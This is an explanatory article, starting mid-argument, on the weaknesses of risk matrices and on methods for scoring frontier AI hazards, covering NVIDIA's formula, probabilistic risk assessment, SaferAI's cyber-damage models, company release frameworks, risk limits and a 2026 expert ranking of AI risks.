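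The bottom row and left column can't have a red cell either. Their cells include hazards with a frequency or severity close to zero, which do less harm than some hazards in the green corner cell.

Cox added two more conditions. **Betweenness** requires a hazard to pass through an intermediate colour between green and red as its frequency and severity rise together. **Consistent colouring** requires, roughly, that hazards with equal expected harm have the same colour. No grid can achieve this for every hazard, so Cox applies it strictly only to red and green.

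Under all three conditions, the left column and bottom row must be green, and the column and row next to them can't contain any red. There is then only one way to colour a 3 × 3 grid with three colours: five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top right corner. A 4 × 4 grid must have seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

These grids can still put hazards in the wrong order. On the 3 × 3 grid, a hazard with a frequency of 0.3 and the maximum severity of 1 is green, even though its expected harm is 0.3. A hazard whose frequency and severity are both 0.34 is yellow, but its expected harm is only about 0.12. The conditions only guarantee that red hazards are worse than green ones.

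The colouring that the theorem requires also depends on scales that start at zero. The matrix for the running example has medium cells in its left column and bottom row, which the theorem would rule out, but it satisfies weak consistency because every high hazard does at least 10 units of harm a year and every low one does less. This is possible because its lowest bands start at 0.001 events a year and 10 loss units, so no cell contains hazards that do almost no harm.

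### When a matrix is worse than a coin toss

Cox claims that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and gives less than 10% as an example. A comparison is unambiguous if the colours guarantee the order wherever the two hazards are within their cells, so the matrices don't necessarily get the other pairs wrong.

Suppose a 2 × 2 risk matrix splits frequency and severity, each scaled from 0 to 1, at 0.5. A hazard is high priority if both ratings are high, low priority if both are low, and medium priority otherwise. These priorities guarantee the order of two hazards by expected harm only if one is high and the other is low. If frequency and severity are independent and uniformly distributed, this happens for 12.5% of pairs. Cox's own colour schemes guarantee the order of about 12% of pairs on a 3 × 3 grid and 22%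 on a 4 × 4 grid. But the 2 × 2 matrix assigns different priorities to 62.5% of pairs and orders 92% of those correctly. If a coin toss breaks the ties, it ranks 76% of all pairs correctly.

The results are much worse if severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. In Cox's example, every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity.

| Severity | Frequency | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
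| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |

The second hazard has more than twice the expected harm but gets the lower rating. In every pair with different ratings, the more harmful hazard is rated lower, because all the low hazards have expected harms between 0.125 and 0.141 and all the medium ones are below 0.125. A coin toss would get half of these pairs right. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 and a coin toss breaks ties, the matrix ranks only 28% of all pairs correctly.

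The result depends heavily on where the hazards lie. If frequency and severity add up to 1.25 instead of 0.75, and neither can exceed 1, every high hazard has an expected harm above 0.375 and every medium one falls below it. The matrix then ranks every pair with different ratings correctly, although the correlation between frequency and severity is −1 in both cases. If the total is 1, every hazard is medium and the matrix gives no information. A negative correlation is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself make a matrix worse than chance.

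### Blood infections and drinking water

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on real hazards. They argue that negative correlations are common because people work to make severe events rare. They considered drinking water, where risk matrices are widespread, but chose infections from blood transfusions because they found that little of the water monitoring data could readily be used to estimate health risks.

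They placed 12 infections on a matrix, using Canadian frequency data from 1987 to 1996 and assigning severities from 10 to 100,000 by judgement. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81. The low category covered a thousandfold range of expected harm, from 0.003 to 3, but the matrix didn't rank any infection above one with greater expected harm. The Epstein–Barr virus, in the medium category, had an expected harm of 90, well above that range.

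Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after they invented four more infections to fill a gap in the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, with expected harms of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated the real TT virus low, with an expected harm of 3. The invented infections came from the edges of the range that a fitted curve predicted, so a reversal is plausible with realistic numbers, but the study doesn't show that one happened. The researchers conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

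There is less evidence about drinking water. *A critical review of risk matrices used in water safety planning* (2023) notes that no study had yet evaluated whether the matrices in water safety plans were designed well enough to assess risks accurately.

### Scoring conventions in the petroleum industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel wrote *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, which the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) published in 2014. For this paper, they searched a database of petroleum papers and got 527 results. They kept papers from 2000 or later that recommended matrices and showed one in use, then removed repeated examples, which left 30.

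In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher score meant a more likely or more serious outcome, while in the other five a lower score did. This choice can change the ranking when analysts multiply the scores. Suppose one hazard has likelihood level 5 and severity level 1, and another has level 3 on both. If the scores match the levels and higher is worse, the products are 5 and 9, and the second hazard ranks first. If the scores are reversed, so that level 5 gets a score of 1 and level 1 gets a score of 5, the products are still 5 and 9, but the first hazard ranks first because a lower product is now worse.

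Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the categories. Except when severity had ascending scores, this changed the ranking, and even a small change in width could alter it greatly. Most of the papers also coloured their grids inconsistently, for example by marking some cells red that were less risky than some yellow ones. The sample contained only papers that promoted matrices, so it doesn't show how often a bad matrix led a company to a bad decision.

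An open-ended top category can also cause errors. In one matrix the researchers describe, the top category covers all losses above $20 million, so a loss of $50 billion would get the same score as one of $20 million. Frequency categories can have the same problem. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the second leak ranks higher because each spill is larger. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

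Some scoring rules are hard to justify. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army matrix that gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and severity a weight of 0.6, with no explanation. The scores printed in the matrix come from adding the weighted scores, so the weights affect the ranking. An "almost certain" event with "negligible" consequences gets 2.6, the same as an "unlikely" event with "serious" consequences. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted scores instead, which would make the weights irrelevant to the ranking.

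### How people fill in and read matrices

Raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which makes range compression worse. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, cites Douglas Hubbard's analysis of information-technology projects, in which 75% of scores were 3 or 4. If likelihood and severity scores each followed this pattern independently on a five-level scale, 56% of hazards would fall in four of the matrix's 25 cells. Talbot replies that most hazards on a register really do belong near the middle, since organisations have already dealt with frequent disasters and don't list trivial harms such as paper cuts. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the clustering is bias. Either way, the matrix does little to separate the hazards that an organisation most often has to compare.

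*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. In the first, people read about flood risks in a short text or in one of three kinds of matrix, then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks. They averaged 7.60 correct answers with a standard matrix and 7.21 with the text, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enlarging the cells towards the top right raised the average only to 7.75.

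The second experiment changed the labels on the levels. Each level stood for a likelihood or impact five times as great as the one before, and the researchers told participants this. People averaged 10.39 correct answers with the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, compared with 7.61 with labels from 1 to 5. The new labels also helped people who saw only text, so most of the benefit didn't come from the grid. Participants saw only one or two risks at a time, and few had used matrices before. A matrix might be more helpful to a manager comparing thirty hazards.

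Colours can also affect decisions. According to a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, people in its studies favoured actions that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. In the running example, cutting A's frequency from 0.1 to 0.09 would prevent 1 unit of harm a year and move A from high to medium. Halving the frequency of an equally severe hazard from 0.8 to 0.4 would prevent 40 units but leave that hazard in the high cell. The leaflet recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

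### What defenders say

Talbot, a consultant who also promotes risk-assessment software, argues that many critics test badly designed matrices or treat them as the only tool in use. He accepts that multiplying likelihood and severity scores is a mistake. Using logarithmic bands and adding the levels is an improvement. With tenfold bands, two hazards with the same sum can differ up to a hundredfold in expected harm. If the ratings are correct, though, a hazard whose sum is higher by 2 or more is certain to be worse. This only works if every band has an upper and a lower limit, and readers have to understand the scale. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic scales.

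Another common defence is that a matrix only has to screen hazards by picking out those that deserve a closer look. Talbot says that treating the ten highest-priority risks well usually deals adequately with the next twenty, though his only evidence is his own experience. Exact order matters less for screening, but a hazard that falls below the cutoff may never be looked at again. Suppose a hazard does ten times as much harm as the cutoff allows. If frequency and severity are each typically wrong by a factor of 3, the estimate will fall below the cutoff 7% of the time, even before the grid adds its own error. If they are each typically wrong by a factor of 10, the figure is 24%. Setting the cutoff ten times lower reduces the 24% to 8%, but means studying more hazards.

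Matrices may also help people discuss hazards and record their decisions. Talbot fairly complains that researchers have rarely studied these benefits, but the lack of research also leaves the defence of matrices with little support. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions. Talbot's observation that many successful organisations use them is weak evidence, because unsuccessful organisations may use them just as often. People could also discuss a table of estimated frequencies and severities, with a reason for each estimate, which would preserve more information than a coloured cell.

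Defenders of risk matrices also argue that crude ratings don't justify a finer scale. The comparison of multiplication with the grid partly supports them, since the grid added almost no error when each input was typically wrong by a factor of 10. But a rater who can choose the band from 0.01 to 0.1 can instead write "about 0.03, give or take a factor of 3", which is no more precise and avoids a sudden change in priority at 0.1.

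Wall would go further and have experts help build a quantitative model instead of filling in matrix cells. His example is a simulation of earthquake damage, based on geological records and engineers' knowledge of buildings. This is good advice for earthquakes, but an unprecedented hazard has no such records, so the model's inputs would again be guesses.

A less demanding repair is to let raters mark a range of likelihoods and severities instead of a single cell. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz had healthcare professionals assess the same scenarios with a standard matrix and with ranges. They call their study the first empirical comparison of the two, so there is little evidence yet on whether ranges lead to better decisions. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) describe uncertainty as "frequently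 inadequately addressed" in the field.

### When ratings may be wrong by more than one category

When ratings are given as ranges, a matrix can leave most decisions uncertain. Suppose a 5 × 5 grid has tenfold bands, and an organisation studies every hazard whose two levels add up to 6 or more. If each rating could be one level too high or too low, the decision is certain for only 9 of the 25 cells: six that require a study and three that don't. If each rating could be off by two levels, the decision is certain only for the cell rated 5 on both scales. Even a hazard rated 1 on both scales could belong at level 3 on both, which would require a study.

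Ranking hazards is even harder. If each rating could be wrong by one level, two hazards' sums must differ by at least 6 to guarantee their order. If each rating could be wrong by two levels, the sums must differ by at least 10. The largest possible difference on this grid is 8, so no pair has a guaranteed order.

A matrix can still be better than guessing when hazards differ greatly in expected harm. If each input is typically wrong by a factor of 30, or about one and a half levels, the ratings correctly order two hazards about 75% of the time when their expected harms differ a hundredfold, and about 91% of the time when they differ ten-thousandfold. That is accurate enough to choose which hazard to study first, if the organisation will get to the others later, but not to dismiss a hazard permanently because it got a low rating.

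## What do harm scores for frontier AI measure, and which decisions use them?

Several groups have published methods for scoring the hazards of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, although they have few accidents to count and no agreed unit of harm. The scores range from a product of loosely worded ratings to a simulated yearly loss in dollars. Companies mostly base release decisions on what a model can do rather than on these scores.

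### NVIDIA's formula

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the method that the chipmaker NVIDIA uses for its own AI models. Engineers give each hazard five ratings and combine them into a score from 1 to 64:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

| Rating | Possible values |
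|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The first bracket stands for severity and the second for what NVIDIA calls observability. Confusingly, a high detectability rating means the hazard is hard to detect.

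Severity here is how long a harm lasts plus how fast it arrives. The formula doesn't include the number of people harmed or the size of the loss. If one AI agent instantly and permanently deletes a person's holiday photos, and another does the same to the patient records of every hospital in a country, both hazards get the highest severity, 4. A harm that builds gradually can't get more than 2.5, even if it is permanent and reaches millions of people.

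The severity bracket in NVIDIA's formula runs only from 1 to 4, so the worst harm counts for at most four times as much as the mildest. The frequency rating can't vary more than fourfold either. In the running example, the four hazards differ up to 20-fold in severity and 100-fold in frequency, so the formula compresses both ranges, as a risk matrix does. The frequency labels also aren't defined by numbers, so one engineer may choose "low probability" where another chooses "medium".

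Multiplying by observability follows failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers multiply by a rating of how hard a fault is to detect. But poor detection matters mainly because an unnoticed fault keeps doing harm. If the duration rating already includes that continued harm, the engineer will count it twice.

The score is sensitive to small disagreements. A hazard with medium probability and the middle rating on everything else scores 3 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 12.

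| Change to the ratings | New score |
|---|---|
| Duration from intermittent to transient | 9 |
| Probability from medium to high | 16 |
| Duration from intermittent to permanent | 18 |
| Duration to permanent, and detectability to latent fault | 27 |
| All five ratings one step lower | 2 |
| All five ratings one step higher | 64 |

Two engineers who differ by one step in opposite directions on duration alone get scores of 9 and 18. A panel that is consistently one step too cautious or too relaxed can put the same hazard almost anywhere on the scale. The effect of a step also depends on the other rating in its bracket. Moving from transient to intermittent raises the score by 50% if the onset is gradual but by 20% if it is instantaneous, and nothing about the harm itself explains the difference.

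Each bracket can take only the values 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, so the formula can produce only 36 different scores, four of them above 32. NVIDIA's template for documenting a risk analysis gives disinformation an initial score of 49, which is impossible because the formula produces no scores between 48 and 64.

The template then lists three safeguards (blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and watermarking its output) and gives a remaining score of 5. The safeguards would have to be remarkably effective to reduce the score from 48 to 5, because they would have to lower the probability from "high" to "very low". They couldn't reduce a score of 64 below 6.25. The template is only an illustration, so the mistake may not have affected any real decision. A form that calculated the score from the five ratings would have prevented it.

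### What relative scores can support

NVIDIA presents the score as a way to compare risks, not as an amount of harm. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of any one risk gives little insight because people perceive risk differently. They think comparing risks across models and types of risk is far more valuable, because it helps engineers make better-informed trade-offs when they choose safeguards.

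The argument is sound for error that all the scores share, since shared error leaves their order unchanged. But leaving out the number of people harmed can put hazards in the wrong order, because the omission hardly matters for a hazard that affects one user and matters a great deal for one that affects a country. The score is more defensible for comparing the same hazard before and after a safeguard, provided the safeguard doesn't change the number of people exposed.

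NVIDIA bases its approval rules on a separate rating. The company rates each model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings determines which of five tiers the model is in. A tier 5 model needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, and a tier 4 model needs approval from the head of a business unit. For lower tiers, engineering teams document their own evaluations. Any frontier model would be in tier 5, although NVIDIA said in 2025 that it wasn't developing one.

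Each tier is the highest of three ratings. Finding the highest only requires ranking them, so the tiers avoid the problems of multiplying ordinal numbers. The tiers are also hard to lower, since a driving system stays in tier 3 however well it performs, and a company team can move a model down only by restricting what people can use it for.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has rated the frameworks of NVIDIA and 11 other companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents on 65 weighted criteria. The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. This is a serious gap because engineers can't tell whether a relative risk score of 12 or 27 is acceptable unless somebody has decided which scores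 are too high.

SaferAI's percentages are weighted scores too, and they depend on criteria taken from a framework that its own staff helped write, which draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A low percentage therefore shows how far a document is from SaferAI's standard, but is weak evidence of how dangerous the company's models are.

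### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have a more demanding method, called probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its access to the outside world, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm. In a simple case of misuse, the probability is

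$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

Assessors place the result in a band instead of reporting a precise figure. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 over the assessment period. An estimate in the middle of such a band can be wrong by a factor of about 3 and still fall within it. Severity has six levels, with equivalents for economic damage, lost jobs, environmental damage and other harms.

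| Severity level | Minimum deaths |
|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 |
| 2, tragic | 20 |
| 3, severe | 700 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million |

This scale, unlike NVIDIA's formula, measures how many people are harmed, and its levels range widely enough to distinguish a car crash from a world war. Assessors must record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor can cite that figure as partial evidence for one step, and a reviewer can dispute its relevance without rejecting the whole assessment.

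A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and this conversion can rank a hazard with fewer expected deaths above one with more. For example, a 1 in 5,000 chance of 5 million deaths (1,000 expected deaths) gets risk level 6, while a 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths) gets level 7. The steps between severity levels grow from 20-fold to more than 140-fold, so one cell in the "extreme" column covers about a 1,400-fold range of expected deaths.

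The table also gives likelihood very little weight at the top of the severity scale. For a globally catastrophic outcome, raising the probability a thousandfold, from likelihood level 1 to level 4, moves the risk level only from 6 to 7. This protects the risk level from poor probability estimates, but good evidence about the probability would also barely change it.

The method summarizes a whole AI system by the highest risk level among its scenarios. When a team's members still disagree after discussion, it uses their highest remaining estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably do this so that averaging doesn't hide a serious risk. But the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, a bias called the optimizer's curse, and the bias grows with the number of estimates. Comparisons between systems are therefore fair only if the assessors searched equally hard for scenarios,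 because a system with thirty scenarios could look worse than an equally risky one with three.

When the paper came out, the workbook for these assessments was an alpha version in initial user testing, so the method had no record of accuracy. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the risk levels to be imprecise and not perfectly reproducible, and they prefer a rough answer about the full range of threats to a precise one about a single threat. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the project's website, lists subjective probabilities among the method's weaknesses. It also describes the risk of anchoring, in which ready-made categories and examples keep assessors from imagining others.

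### Simulating the damage from cyberattacks

SaferAI has tried the opposite approach, with detailed models of a few scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a nation state. Each model has the form

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

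The researchers first estimated the damage without useful AI, drawing on crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. They measured ability with two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, which they sorted by difficulty. For example, an expert might estimate an attack's chance of success if the attackers' AI could reliably solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence in that range. A computer then drew values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total damage.

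Modest effects can multiply into a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, for a yearly total of $100 million. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the total rises to about $506 million, roughly five times as much.

Using their models, Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems available at the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios. They estimated a much higher risk for a future AI system that could reliably solve every task in both sets.

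These estimates have several weak points. Only one scenario had a panel of human experts, with nine members. To produce estimates at scale, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked all of the models' answers for implausible values. The models agreed closely with the human panel on probabilities but often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also more confident than the humans, though their narrower ranges are not a sign of greater accuracy. The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and more as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems.

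Neither set of tasks measures social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), although several of the scenarios depend on it. The experts had to infer that ability from tasks such as breaking codes and exploiting software.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a small check that SaferAI ran on its reviewers. The researchers sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for errors that a specialist can recognise, but the check involved only one person and covered the model of attacks without AI, where past attacks provide some evidence. Nobody could have run the same check on estimates of the effects of an AI system that didn't exist yet.

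The proportional increase in damage is more reliable than the dollar total. If the true number of attacking groups in the invented example is 600 instead of 200, the damage is three times as large both with and without AI, so the increase is still fivefold. Errors about the effect of AI don't cancel this way. If the four proportional effects are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, independently of one another, the overall increase is typically wrong by a factor of 2.25.

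Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts could find where they disagree, which is hard when one expert calls a risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate". Their models can also help identify which defence to strengthen, since a simulated attack fails if any required step fails. A security team could use the models this way even if the dollar totals were badly wrong.

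### What release decisions depend on

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Murray and colleagues point out that the thresholds in these frameworks measure what a model can do, not the resulting risk. Companies revise the frameworks often, so the description below covers the versions in force in 2025, along with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI from the same year.

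| Document | What determines the level | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Whether a model has "High" or "Critical" capability | Have sufficient safeguards before release and, for "Critical", during development |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Capability thresholds | Apply stricter standards for security and deployment |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Critical capability levels | Strengthen security and review the case for safety before release |
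| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | How far a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario | Withhold the model or stop developing it until safeguards lower the risk |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Risk tiers based on capabilities, to which a company may add risk estimates | Proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable |

The four companies used severity to decide which capabilities their frameworks would track. Under these frameworks, none of them then decided whether to release a model by multiplying a probability by a severity and comparing the product with a limit. OpenAI limited its framework to severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't state what yearly probability of such harm would be too high. Meta used the term "risk thresholds", but defined them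 by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring estimates of expected harm. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But they may express the estimates in words, as a position in a risk matrix, or as a distribution. A company could therefore meet this requirement by rating a risk's probability "unlikely" and its severity "high", which can't be multiplied to give an expected harm.

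A capability threshold implies a level of acceptable harm, even if nobody has worked it out. In the invented cyberattack example, suppose a company will release a model only if it raises attackers' chance of success from 2% to no more than 4%. That rule allows up to $100 million of extra damage if there are 10,000 attempts a year, and up to $1 billion if there are 100,000. The company's tests would give the same result either way, because they measure only what the model can do.

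Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Many commitments contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", including some about pausing development. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to take more risk than the rest. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a regulator would struggle to prove a violation when the company committed only to consider something.

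### Why a limit needs better numbers than a ranking

An error shared by all the estimates leaves their ranking unchanged but can put a hazard on the wrong side of a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to add at most $1 billion a year in expected cyber damage. A company's median estimates are $300 million for one model and $600 million for another. The main source of error is the number of attackers, which the company assumed to be the same for both models.

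The second model is worse however many attackers there are. Whether either model meets the limit depends on how large the error could be. The table assumes lognormal errors and no other evidence about the damage.

| Typical shared error | Chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion (first model, second model) | Average damage over the possible errors (first model, second model) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 14%, 32% | $0.55 billion, $1.1 billion |
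| Factor of 10 | 30%, 41% | $4.3 billion, $8.5 billion |

With a typical error of a factor of 3, the second model's average damage exceeds the limit even though its median estimate is well below $1 billion. With a factor of 10, both models exceed the limit. A company that compares only its median estimate with the limit would approve both models in every row.

The regulator can compensate for this with a safety margin. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 5%, it would have to require a median estimate at least 6 times lower than the limit if the typical error were a factor of 3, and 44 times lower if it were a factor of 10. The larger margin would rule out any model with a median estimate above about $23 million, including many harmless ones. Better data about attackers would reduce the margin for every model, so they may be more useful to a regulator than to a company that only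 wants to rank its own models.

### Should governments or companies set explicit risk limits?

The debate about explicit limits for AI largely starts from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. They describe a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, but harder to evaluate reliably.

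US aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues cite this limit as an example for AI to follow, and argue that numerical estimates let people compare AI with better-studied dangers and learn from mistakes. If researchers predict a tenfold rise in damage and it doesn't happen, they can look for the error in their model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

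Stelling and colleagues also argue that stating a risk tolerance makes a company more accountable. A company that picks safeguards without stating one has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can't examine that choice or see if the company later accepts more risk, as they could with a published limit.

The main difficulty is that AI developers can't estimate failure rates the way aviation engineers do. To show with 95% confidence that a type of plane met the standard, flight records alone would have to cover about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of individual parts. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, people can't divide a modern AI model into parts in this way, and the model's behaviour can change when its developer retrains it. Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker can also adapt to a safeguard.

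Disagreement between experts could make a limit unusable for the worst hazards. If a government had set a 5% limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, whether the risk exceeded it would have depended on which group in the 2022 forecasting tournament the government asked, because the AI experts' median estimate was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Both medians exceed 1%, so a 1% limit would have avoided this conflict, but it would not have made either estimate more accurate.

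Companies also have a financial interest in the results of their risk estimates. A developer that estimates its own risk can choose among many defensible assumptions, and a firm limit gives it a strong reason to choose those that put the estimate just below that limit. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade the estimates. Independent checks would help, but seven of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on involving internal auditors. Capability thresholds create a similar incentive, since a company can test its model half-heartedly. However, an outsider can repeat a capability test more easily than an estimate of how many criminals will want to use the model.

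Another weakness of limiting the risk from each release is that the increases compound. If each new model may raise yearly damage by up to 10% over the level at the time of its release, ten releases can multiply that damage by 2.6 without breaking the rule. A limit on total damage would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the allowance among competing companies, and no company can calculate its own share of the damage without knowing what the others have released.

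Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend a compromise in which companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to ultimately set the risk limits, and would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti and Halstead that links risk limits to capability thresholds by estimating, for example, how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled a further 10% of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza.

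The compromise doesn't remove the error in the risk estimate, since a poor estimate will put the capability threshold in the wrong place. But it lets people argue about the estimate in public before a particular model is waiting for release, and the company can then test whether its model reaches the threshold. Somebody also has to repeat the calculation as conditions change. If the number of attackers triples, a threshold that once corresponded to $100 million of extra damage a year will correspond to $300 million, even though the test results haven't changed.

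## How firm is the 2026 expert ranking of 24 AI risks?

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The five highest-scoring risks are almost tied. Converting the ratings into expected losses moves one of them below at least two lower-scoring risks, but three of the five stay near the top on every measure in the study.

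### How the study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method. Experts answered the same questions in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, they saw the group's ratings and reasons, and they could then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

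For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, while under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

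| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

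Eight other kinds of harm, including loss of privacy and damage to democracy, had their own descriptions at each level. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study.

The researchers summarised each risk by its mean severity, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by the points. A risk with all its points on level 3 scores 3, and so does a risk with half its points on level 1 and half on level 5. These five risks scored highest under business as usual:

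| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or an AI system's own goals. The researchers acknowledge the two overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both. "Competitive dynamics" means racing to release AI systems before they are safe.

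### What the intervals leave out

False information ranks fifth, with a mean severity 0.05 below that of the first-ranked risk. It would have tied for first if the experts had moved 5 of their 100 points for it up one severity level.

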